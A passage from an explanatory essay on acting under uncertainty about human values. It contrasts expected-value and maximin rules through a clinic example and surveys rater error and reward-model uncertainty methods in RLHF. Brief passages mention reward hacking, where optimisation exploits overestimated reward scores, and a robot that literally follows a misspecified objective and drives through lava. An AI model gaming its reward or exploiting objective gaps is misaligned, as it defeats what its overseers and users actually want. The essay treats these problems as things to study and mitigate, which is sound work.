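# Robust optimisation or probability: how to act on uncertain estimates of human values

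## Two ways to act on an uncertain estimate of human values

People who decide on behalf of others often have to estimate what those others value. A hospital does this when it decides how doctors should talk to patients, and a company does it when it trains an AI system to give answers that users will find good. The usual method is to ask people to choose between options and infer their values from their choices. The estimate is never exact, because people make mistakes when they answer, the people asked may differ from those the decision affects, and the wording of a question may change the answer.

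Decision theory offers two main ways to act on an uncertain estimate of human values. Someone who follows *expected value* assigns probabilities to the values people might hold and chooses the action with the best average result. Someone who follows *robust optimisation* considers a neighbourhood of the estimate, the set of values close enough to it to deserve attention, and chooses the action whose worst result in that neighbourhood is best. The two methods can lead to different actions from the same estimate.

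### From labels to hidden scores

A *label* is one recorded judgement, usually about which of two options is better. A *rater* is the person who gives it, or a model standing in for a person. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, raters compare two sequences of driving manoeuvres and mark the more ethically appropriate one. The researchers infer scores for manoeuvres such as braking or overtaking from these choices, rather than asking raters for them. They assume that each option has a hidden value and that raters choose options with higher values more often.

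The usual link between hidden scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options A and B have hidden scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting runs the other way. If 70 per cent of the labels favour A, the gap that makes those labels most probable is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

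*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) connects the randomness in the formula with models in which a person compares two utilities, each with a random error added. Errors that follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, give the logistic formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors in 1927, which give a closely related formula.

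When there are many options, nobody can estimate a separate score for each. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common simplification in which each option has a list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them, so the unknown is the list of weights. An estimate of human values is an estimate of $w$, which denotes whatever the labels leave unknown, whether a list of weights or a single number. The score of action $a$ if $w$ is the truth is $u(a, w)$.

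Much recent work on uncertain estimates of human values comes from language model training. A *reward model* is a function, fitted to labels, that gives each option a score meant to represent its value to people. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means training an AI system to score well on a reward model fitted to raters' labels. A penalty for moving away from the starting system keeps its outputs similar to those the raters judged.

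*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on labels without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but computes the score from the language model itself, as the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made an answer.

The scores are an imperfect measure of what people value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model approximates people's preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation, with the score reflecting whatever raters responded to in the options they happened to see. Comparisons also don't show how good anything is in absolute terms. As Liu and colleagues note, the formula uses only differences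 between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This matters a good deal to one of the two rules.

### The two rules as formulas

The simplest way to act on an estimate is to fit a model, then take the action that would be best if the model were exactly right. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls this as-if optimisation. Plain RLHF works this way, since developers fit one reward model and train against it. The weakness is that searching for the highest estimated score tends to find options whose scores are overestimated. Liu and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons in the data, because the search leads to options where the model's errors are large.

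Expected value and maximin both keep the uncertainty in view. Under expected value, the decision-maker needs a *posterior*, the probability distribution over possible values of $w$ after taking the labels into account, and solves

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[u(a, w)]$$

where the average runs over the posterior. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial belongs to this tradition. They place a probability distribution over whole utility functions, update it on the recorded comparisons and predict that a person will choose the option with the highest expected utility.

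Under *maximin*, the decision-maker needs a *neighbourhood* $N$ of values around the estimate and no probabilities within it, and solves

$$\max_a \; \min_{w \in N} \; u(a, w)$$

The size of the neighbourhood is its *radius*, which somebody has to set from data or by judgement. A neighbourhood can also be built directly from the preferences people have stated. *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* uses the set of all utility functions that fit certain criteria, such as a preference for some lotteries over others or a dislike of risk. It treats the choice as a robust optimisation problem over that set, and illustrates the method by dividing money between investments.

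Logic alone only partly settles which formula to use. Nearly everyone accepts that a decision-maker should drop an action if another does at least as well for every possible $w$ and better for at least one. Manski writes that there is "no clearly best way to choose" among the remaining actions, and he lists a third criterion, minimax regret, which limits the shortfall from the best available action.

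### Wald, Savage and operations research

Maximin came from statistics. In 1939, Abraham Wald proposed that a statistician should choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. This rule is called minimax because Wald counted losses; maximin is the same idea applied to gains. He wanted a rule for people who had no probability distribution over the possible states of the world, or did not trust the one they had. He later recast the problem as a game against Nature. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) quotes his guarded defence from 1950, that Nature does not want to hurt anybody, but since its choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) used the theory of two-person zero-sum games to prove that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions.

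Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group, chose probability instead. He drew on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a reasonable person facing uncertainty already attaches numbers to events and that these numbers behave as probabilities. If so, nobody is ever in the complete ignorance that minimax assumes, and a person can maximise expected utility. Savage built this into an axiomatic theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to Giocoli, the book failed in its stated aim of giving the standard methods of statistics a new foundation, but its theory later became economists' definition of rational choice.

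Savage left room for minimax only in group decisions. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he argued that it may be indispensable when a group's members assign different probabilities, because they have no shared beliefs to rely on, whereas a single person can always rely on her own. Estimates of human values often serve such groups.

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems such as stock, transport and power supply, developed both ideas into practical methods. Stochastic programming treats the uncertain quantities as random with a known distribution and optimises an average. Robust optimisation, which became a discipline of its own in the 1970s, selects a plan that performs acceptably across a set of possible quantities, usually by applying Wald's rule. Both methods also apply when the uncertain quantity is what people want.

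### A clinic and its letters

Suppose a clinic must choose one kind of letter for giving patients bad news. A share $w$ of patients want full candour, and the rest want the news broken softly. Patients who want candour give a blunt letter 10 points and the rest give it 0, so it scores $10w$ on average. A gentle letter gets the opposite ratings, so it averages $10(1-w)$. A tactful letter, which states the diagnosis plainly but surrounds it with reassurance, gets 6 from everybody. The clinic has asked some patients which letter they would prefer, and it estimates that $w = 0.7$.

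If the posterior mean is 0.7, the expected values are 7 for the blunt letter, 6 for the tactful one and 3 for the gentle one, so a clinic that maximises expected value sends the blunt letter. Under maximin, the clinic compares each letter's worst score over every $w$ within some radius $r$ of 0.7. The blunt letter's worst score is $7 - 10r$, at the bottom of that range, and the gentle letter's is $3 - 10r$, at the top.

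| Letter | Score | At w = 0.7 | Worst case, radius 0.05 | Worst case, radius 0.1 | Worst case, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10w | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Tactful | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gentle | 10(1 − w) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

Maximin also selects the blunt letter when the radius is below 0.1, but above that it selects the tactful one. This threshold is the *break-even radius*, at which maximin stops selecting the option that expected value selects. Below it, the blunt letter beats the tactful one at every $w$ in the neighbourhood, so anyone who accepts Manski's test for dropping an action must send the blunt letter. The two rules disagree once the clinic takes seriously the possibility that fewer than 60 per cent of its patients want candour.

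Each letter's score is linear in $w$: it has the form $c + bw$, with a slope $b$ of 10 for blunt, −10 for gentle and 0 for tactful. For any score of that form,

$$\mathbb{E}[c + bw] = c + b\,\mathbb{E}[w]$$

$$\min_{|w - \hat{w}| \le r} (c + bw) = c + b\hat{w} - |b|\,r$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the estimate. In the expected-value formula the posterior has shrunk to a single number, its mean. The clinic might be certain that $w$ is 0.7. It might think every value from 0.5 to 0.9 equally likely, or give even odds to 0.4 and 1.0. The blunt letter has an expected score of 7 in all three cases and the clinic sends it in all three, although in the last there is an even chance that it will score only 4. With linear scores, then, expected value comes to the same thing as as-if optimisation on the posterior mean. Curvature would change this. If the blunt letter scored $10w^2$, its expected score would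 be 4.9 in the certain case and 5.8 with the even odds, so the spread would count too.

Maximin ignores nearly all the information that expected value uses. With a neighbourhood from 0.5 to 0.9, the clinic sends the tactful letter whether the true value is almost surely close to 0.7 or almost surely close to 0.5. Only the edge of the range enters the calculation, and for the blunt letter only the lower edge matters, so raising the top from 0.9 to 1.0 would not change the choice. As the second formula shows, maximin penalises each option in proportion to how strongly its score depends on the uncertain quantity. AI developers use penalties of the same form. Liu and colleagues describe training that subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score from each estimated reward, alongside the milder remedy of averaging several reward models.

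The two rules are closely related. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice in expectation under some probability distribution. At a radius of 0.2, the clinic that follows maximin acts exactly like one that maximises expected value and is certain that $w$ is 0.5. An advocate of expected value will ask why anyone should act on that belief when the estimate is 0.7. A defender of maximin has to reply that the estimate may be wrong in a way that the posterior does not reflect.

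The example assumes that the clinic's scale has a fixed zero, which labels from comparisons do not supply. Subtracting $10w$ from all three scores leaves every difference between letters unchanged at each value of $w$, so the blunt letter's expected value is still one point higher than the tactful letter's. But the blunt letter now scores 0 at every value of $w$, while the tactful letter scores $6 - 10w$, which is negative across the upper part of the range, so maximin selects the blunt letter at every radius. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting all the rewards for a given prompt by the same amount changes neither the preference probabilities nor the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. Maximin over several candidate reward functions can change its recommendation when the shift differs between candidates, so anyone who applies it to scores from comparisons has to fix the zero first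 and justify the choice.

### Why the kind of error matters

If the true share is 0.55, the blunt letter scores 5.5, half a point less than the tactful one. If the true share is 0.7, as estimated, the tactful letter scores a full point less than the blunt one. Which risk deserves more weight depends on how the estimate was obtained, and the clinic can't tell that from the number alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a culture and often in a hurry, and notes that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

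With linear scores, an error that widens the posterior without shifting its mean does no harm to a clinic that maximises expected value. An error that shifts the mean can make the clinic choose the wrong letter, and if the clinic's model of its labels omits that error, collecting more labels only narrows the posterior around the wrong value. Maximin can guard against a shifted mean, but only if the neighbourhood includes the true values, and the clinic gives up some expected value whenever the estimate was sound. The clinic therefore needs to know what kind of error its patients' answers are likely to contain before it chooses a rule.

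## Finding out which error the estimate contains

The clinic's estimate of 70 per cent is ten points above the 60 per cent at which its choice of letter changes. The clinic can look for errors in the estimate by asking the same people again, checking answers against a trusted reference, asking the question in different ways, and comparing groups of patients. Each test detects only some errors.

### What the observed share is made of

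Suppose $n$ patients answer a question with wording $f$. The share who choose candour is

$$\hat{p}_f = w + b + s_f + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ is the true share among all the patients who will receive letters. The term $b$ is *rater bias*, an error that the raters share. For example, people who answer surveys may like plain speaking more than other patients do. The term $s_f$ is the effect of the *frame*, a feature of the question that changes the answer without changing the options. The term $\varepsilon$ is *noise*, which consists of independent errors that average out as labels accumulate, including chance variation in who was asked.

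The typical size of the noise is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a share of 70 per cent, that is 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels, 2.3 with 400 and 0.5 with 10,000, so halving the noise takes four times as many labels. Rater bias and the frame shift don't depend on $n$. As the number of labels grows, the estimate from each wording approaches its own limit, $w + b + s_f$. If $b$ is 12 points and the wording causes no shift, a clinic with 10,000 answers will report 70 per cent, give or take one point, when the truth is 58 and the clinic should be sending the tactful letter.

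The square-root rule needs independent labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If the shifts are independent and centred on the rater's usual view, they behave as noise. If they persist in one direction, averaging does not remove them, even when raters are independent of each other. Correlation between raters also reduces the number of labels that count as separate evidence. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan without new data, but these statistical points hold whatever causes the shifts. They also explain why many labels from a few people are less informative than they seem. If $R$ raters give $m$ labels each, the variance of the average is roughly $\tau^2/R + \sigma^2/(Rm)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of stable differences between raters and $\sigma^2$ that of occasional error.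 Increasing $m$ reduces only the second term.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in preference labels. One cause they list is that a rater may judge differently at different times, which on its own would mostly average out. Other causes they list, such as errors by AI judges used in place of people, could well be shared across labels and so would not average out.

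Random slips have one effect on two-way choices that adding more raters does not remove. If the true share is $w$ and raters give the opposite of their real answer with probability $e$, the expected share is $w + e(1 - 2w)$, which is closer to one half. A true share of 70 per cent and a slip rate of 10 per cent give an expected share of 66 per cent. In the formula, this shift is part of $b$, even though random slips cause it.

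| Design | What it estimates | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| One question, one answer per rater | $w + b + s_f$ | Any of the three from the others |
| Same question to the same raters again | Slip rate, and so part of the noise | $w$, $b$ and $s_f$ |
| Random assignment of two wordings | $s_1 - s_2$ | $w$ from $b$, or a neutral wording from a slanted one |
| Comparison with a reference | $b + s_f$, if the reference is right | The raters' error from the reference's |
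| Split into groups A and B | $(w_A + b_A) - (w_B + b_B)$ | Different values from different biases |

Only the comparison with a reference uses outside information about $w$. The other designs compare labels with labels, so any error common to both sides cancels out.

When a decision relies on a reward model fitted to the labels, the fitting adds an error that none of these designs measures. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same labels with the same settings and got widely varying scores for the same answer. Developers can check for this error by retraining the model and comparing the scores.

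### Asking the same rater again

If a rater slips independently with probability $e$ each time she answers, her two answers to the same question differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. The clinic can therefore estimate the slip rate from the share of changed answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a large test of this kind to study how unstable moral preferences affect AI training. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given eight features such as years of life gained and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, so each person saw each repeated scenario six to ten times.

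On average, participants departed from their own most frequent answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who answered by tossing a coin six to ten times would do so only 34 to 38 per cent of the time on average. Answers were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly split. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, because options with closer scores produce more reversals. The noise rate depends on the questions as well as the raters, so the clinic should repeat questions that are about as hard as the ones it relies on.

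People are similarly inconsistent in choices about money. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, put the consistency of risky choices at about 75–85 per cent on average. They attribute the figure to Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, an experiment which found that the noise in such choices faded with repetition for some subjects but not for others. If the figure means the chance that two answers to the same question match, it implies a slip rate of roughly 8 to 15 per cent.

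That percentage isn't directly comparable with the one from the kidney study. A person who departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time gives the same answer on two occasions 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she departs from it 6 per cent of the time, her answers match 89 per cent of the time. The kidney choices therefore match about 68 to 89 per cent of the time, a range that extends both below and above the range for risky choices.

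Memory can distort the test, because a rater who recalls her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. To counter this, Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the left–right position of the patients each time. But shuffling makes a rater who favours whichever patient is on the left appear noisy, when her error is a frame effect. Another remedy is to wait before repeating the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their choices were so much less stable for pairs where they had called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" labels.

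But waiting also gives people time to change their minds. Chen and Liu distinguish response error, where someone expresses a fixed preference wrongly, from a preference that varies with circumstances. Either could explain why a person gives two different answers. Keswani and colleagues tried to tell them apart by fitting a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12), which suggests some real change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why a given person changed, and that researchers would also need to ask for reasons.

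Inconsistent choices may also reflect indifference, since a person who likes two options equally has no reason to pick the same one twice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) designed an experiment around this possibility in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They showed 308 subjects 15 menus of lotteries, five times each and without feedback, and let them avoid or defer a choice at a small expected cost. A clinic could similarly add a "no preference" box.

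Existing datasets sometimes contain accidental repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, where one rater scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as involving content on which nobody could be expected to hold a preference. The cases illustrate instability but don't measure how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

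### Comparing raters with a reference

A rater who misunderstands the question the same way every time passes the repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To find errors like this, the clinic has to compare the answers with something outside them.

The easiest reference to obtain is a question with a known answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses, some of which were identical. Such questions can reveal inattentive raters, but they can't show whether an attentive rater has the right values, because value questions seldom have an answer that everyone knows in advance.

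The next option is to compare ordinary raters with experts. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of AI answers. The two groups agreed on 70 per cent and reached opposite verdicts on 4.5 per cent, so most of their disagreements were not reversals. Telling bias from noise requires the difference between the number of disagreements in each direction, which an agreement rate does not give. The same 70 per cent agreement would suggest a bias towards length if the public had chosen the longer answer in every disputed case, but noise if they had chosen it in half of them.

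The reference may also be wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people labelled pairs from a public dataset of preferences over AI answers and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. The dataset's own researchers and raters had agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time. Agreement of 56.1 per cent is close to chance, which could be evidence against the new raters, the old labels or both. Doctors know about diagnoses, but they would be a doubtful reference for the clinic because they may share their profession's idea of what patients can bear.

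Patients who have already received bad news are a better reference for checking the estimate, as are choices with consequences, such as what patients ask for when a result is waiting. Ghafouri and colleagues list the ability to predict actual choices as one sign of a genuine preference. These references still have gaps, because the patients who come back to answer may be the ones who coped well.

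Raters can also review their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, gave reasons, and later judged whether each label and its reason made sense. Agreement between raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after raters discarded their own labels that they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after they also took account of each other's judgements. Some of the second rise was inevitable, because discarding labels that other raters reject is bound to increase agreement. Disagreement that remains after self-review is more likely to reflect a real difference of opinion.

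A review of the labels should hide who gave each one. Wu showed people a choice they hadn't made, presented it as their own and asked them to justify it. They didn't notice the swap in 91 per cent of 200 trials, and many defended the substituted choice. This shows that asking people whether they stand by a label is a weak check on it. It doesn't prove that the participants had no preference, since some of their justifications matched their original choice.

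### Changing the wording, order or format

To measure a frame effect, the clinic randomly assigns patients to different wordings and compares the average answers. Apart from the wording, the groups then differ only by chance. With 400 patients per wording and shares near 70 per cent, the difference between two groups' shares has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 10-point shift would stand out from chance variation but a 3-point shift would not.

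If 74 per cent choose candour under one wording and 58 per cent under the other, the results differ by 16 points and lead the clinic to different recommendations. More answers would only make both figures more precise. The test doesn't show which wording is neutral, or whether either is.

Counting how many individuals change their answers is a worse measure, because noise changes answers too. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. When requests had the same meaning but different wording, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. But the researchers found the similar requests after the fact, without random assignment. No rater had scored the same wording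 twice either, so we can't tell how many of those ratings would have changed even if the wording had not.

The format in which raters answer can matter as much as the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared an AI model's ratings and rankings of the same AI responses and found that they contradicted each other 58 per cent of the time. The model's randomness setting was zero, so it would probably have given the same answers if asked again in either format.

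### Splitting raters by group

When each rater is consistent over time but raters disagree with each other, noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In the study of similarity ratings, raters saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point on the five-point scale. But agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on an index like the one above. Allowing a one-point difference makes this a loose test of consistency, but the contrast suggests that raters were applying different standards.

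*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for estimating how much of the error in a label comes from the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater and the circumstances of the occasion. The model also allows the right answer to differ between raters. Chew and colleagues applied it to the sentence-pair data that the four raters had reviewed. Departures from the consensus label varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), then between raters (0.30) and between rounds of labelling (0.22). Four people are too few to estimate the variation between raters precisely. The paper also proposes checking whether particular pairs of raters consistently endorse each other's judgements. Such pairs would suggest several coherent points of view, which a split by age or sex might miss.

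*NUTMEG* (2025) uses known subpopulations to keep systematic disagreement while filtering out noise. The clinic could do the same with, say, older and younger patients. If 80 per cent of the younger patients and 50 per cent of the older ones choose candour, and the gap persists when the clinic rewords the question, the groups may want different letters. They may also read "candour" differently, or the older patients may be more reluctant to make demands of a doctor. Interviews about how patients understood the question would help to separate these explanations, as would a reference for each group.

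Consistent raters can give different answers from inconsistent ones. In PluriHarms, raters with below-median inconsistency scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

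Either way, it complicates the popular practice of using repeat tests to give more weight to people whose answers stay the same. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, does this by repeating 20 of its 1,800 scenarios. The weighting reduces noise, but it also gives full weight to anyone with a consistent bias and moves the estimate towards the views of consistent people. Before dropping its least consistent patients, the clinic should compute the share with and without them. If the two figures fall on opposite sides of 60 per cent, dropping those patients changes which letter goes out, and the clinic needs a reason to believe that the remaining patients represent the others' views.

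## Acting on a probability distribution over values

Once the clinic has decided whose answers to count, it can use them to compute a posterior and send the letter with the highest expected score. Suppose it has labels from 40 patients, 28 of whom favour candour.

### The clinic's posterior, step by step

The clinic first chooses which unknown quantity to estimate, here $w$, the share of all future patients who want full candour. Doubt about $w$ is different from variation between patients, because more labels reduce the doubt but patients will still want different things. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, estimate this kind of variation by simulating drivers who pick their own routes and learning how route preferences are spread across drivers and road conditions. The clinic would need a distribution like that to tailor its letters, but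 it needs only $w$ if it sends everyone the same letter.

Next the clinic chooses a prior, its distribution for $w$ before it sees any labels. A uniform prior makes every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. It is the Beta distribution with α = β = 1. A Beta distribution's density is proportional to $w^{\alpha-1}(1-w)^{\beta-1}$.

The third step is to model how labels arise from values. In the simplest model, each patient independently chooses candour with probability $w$. This model assumes that the rater bias $b$ and the frame shift $s_f$ are zero, which matters more than anything else in the calculation.

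The clinic then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by the probability of the labels:

$$p(w \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; 1 \times w^{28}(1-w)^{12}$$

The posterior is a Beta(29, 13) distribution, with a mean of 29/42, or 0.69, and a standard deviation of 0.07. To update the prior, we just add the votes for candour to α and the votes against it to β. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also treats the two parameters as counts of positive and negative feedback.

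Finally, the clinic compares expected scores. The blunt letter gets 6.9, the tactful letter 6 and the gentle letter 3.1, so the clinic sends the blunt letter. There is still roughly a one in ten chance that $w$ is below 0.6, in which case the tactful letter is better, though usually only a little. Learning $w$ exactly before choosing would raise the clinic's average score by only about 0.04 points. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information. It is small enough that the clinic might reasonably stop asking, provided that its model of the labels is right.

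### When the values are a large reward model

A reward model may have billions of weights, and no simple formula gives their posterior distribution. Ordinary training doesn't try to estimate it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model fitted to labels in the usual way returns a score with no indication of how uncertain it is. Researchers can approximate the posterior in several ways.

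The most common way to estimate uncertainty is an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random weights and sometimes train on different samples of the labels. The average of their scores is the estimate, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Because training many complete models takes a lot of compute, some researchers keep one language model fixed and train several small output networks on the features it computes, a design that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes in detail. Dropout uses even less compute by switching off random parts of a single network and using the varying outputs as if they came from different models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) lists ensembles and dropout among the most widely used methods.

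An ensemble shows how much a score depends on randomness in training and on which labels the developers happened to collect, but it misses any error that all its members learn. If raters favour long answers whatever their quality, ten models trained on their labels will all score long answers highly. Banerjee and colleagues, who found that identically trained models disagree, exclude this case from their analysis by assuming that each score equals the true reward plus an independent error with a mean of zero. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly makes a similar assumption, that disagreement among models and among raters bounds the expected error in the reward. Singha's tests used simulated raters, so they can't show whether the assumption holds for people.

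Disagreement between models is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. For Gaussian scores, the relative error in the estimated variance is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ with $K$ models. Hahami and colleagues calculate an error of 71 per cent for five models, and it would still be 47 per cent for ten.

A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one model. The developers freeze everything except the final layer, so that the score of an option is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta^\top z$. They find the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ and place a Gaussian distribution around them, with a width that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away. This is the Laplace approximation. For Bradley–Terry labels it gives

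$$\text{variance of score} = z^\top \Sigma\, z, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two options in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first, and λ is the strength of the prior. An option gets a wide distribution when its features differ from the rest in ways that few comparisons have tested. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds this calculation to a finished reward model with a last layer of about 512 weights.

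The method can understate uncertainty in two ways. If the frozen features do not distinguish a tactful letter from an evasive one, no distribution over the last layer's weights can represent uncertainty about which of them patients value. Every label also adds to $\Sigma^{-1}$ whether or not the rater was biased, so a thousand labels with a shared error shrink the variance about as much as a thousand accurate ones.

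Other researchers train a model to produce a distribution directly. A common version outputs a mean and a variance for each option, with the variance representing ambiguity in the labels. Collecting more labels gives a better estimate of this variance but does not remove the variance itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models ambiguity with a random representation of each answer and, separately, ignorance with random last-layer weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a posterior from a few examples supplied while the model is in use.

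Xu and colleagues focus on options that raters have seldom compared. Ordinary fitting may give a very high score to an option that has won its only two comparisons, despite the thin evidence. Xu and colleagues instead give each option a Beta distribution for its chance of beating the average option, and define the reward as the log-odds of that chance. The distribution is wide when comparisons are few. This definition also sets the average option's reward to zero, fixing a point on the scale that comparisons alone don't determine. One weakness is that they learn the Beta distribution from the same comparisons they then use to update it, which counts the evidence twice and tends to make the posterior too narrow.

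### Checking the probabilities against new labels

A reward model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. When it gives options a 70 per cent chance of winning, raters should choose those options about 70 per cent of the time. To check this, developers set some labels aside during training, sort the model's forecasts for them into bins, and compute the expected calibration error:

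$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed share}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ comparisons fall in bin $m$. Suppose a model forecasts 90 per cent for 100 comparisons and gets 75 right, then forecasts 60 per cent for another 100 and gets 58 right. Its error is half of 0.15 plus half of 0.02, or 0.085.

Training can make calibration worse. Hahami and colleagues note that labels usually record 51 per cent and 99 per cent preferences as the same vote. They suggest collecting degrees of confidence and training on the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Adjusting the forecasts after training is simpler but may achieve less. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a Bayesian method reduced the calibration error from 0.187 to 0.126, while three standard ways of rescaling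 finished forecasts had little effect. Those models were used to predict whether reasoning steps were correct, so the result may not apply to models of what people value.

A posterior can forecast single labels well and still have the wrong width. Beta(29, 13) and Beta(290, 130) both give the next patient a 69 per cent chance of choosing candour, although the second represents ten times as much evidence. Batches of labels can distinguish them, because the share favouring candour among 40 further patients has a standard deviation of 10 points under the first posterior and under 8 points under the second. A standard deviation of 10 points across repeated batches would therefore be evidence against the narrower posterior.

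*RewardUQ* tests the width of each model's uncertainty more directly. The model gives each option a score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty, and these intervals set upper and lower bounds on the chance that a rater prefers one option to another. The paper measures how far the observed shares fall outside these bounds. Because a model with very wide bounds would pass this test, the paper also reports how often the intervals for two options do not overlap, and how often the model picks the right option when they don't. In its comparison, the model's size and starting point affected performance most. The paper concludes that most earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned to score answers than from a general-purpose one.

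All these checks use labels as the standard of truth, so a model that accurately predicts biased labels counts as perfectly calibrated.

### A stated objective as evidence

A written objective can also be evidence about values. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her objective does not penalise it, and a robot that follows the objective literally may drive through it. The paper proposes that the robot treat her objective as evidence about what she wants, written with particular surroundings in mind.

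The unknown is the list of weights $w^*$ in her true objective. The model of how she comes to write the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)$$

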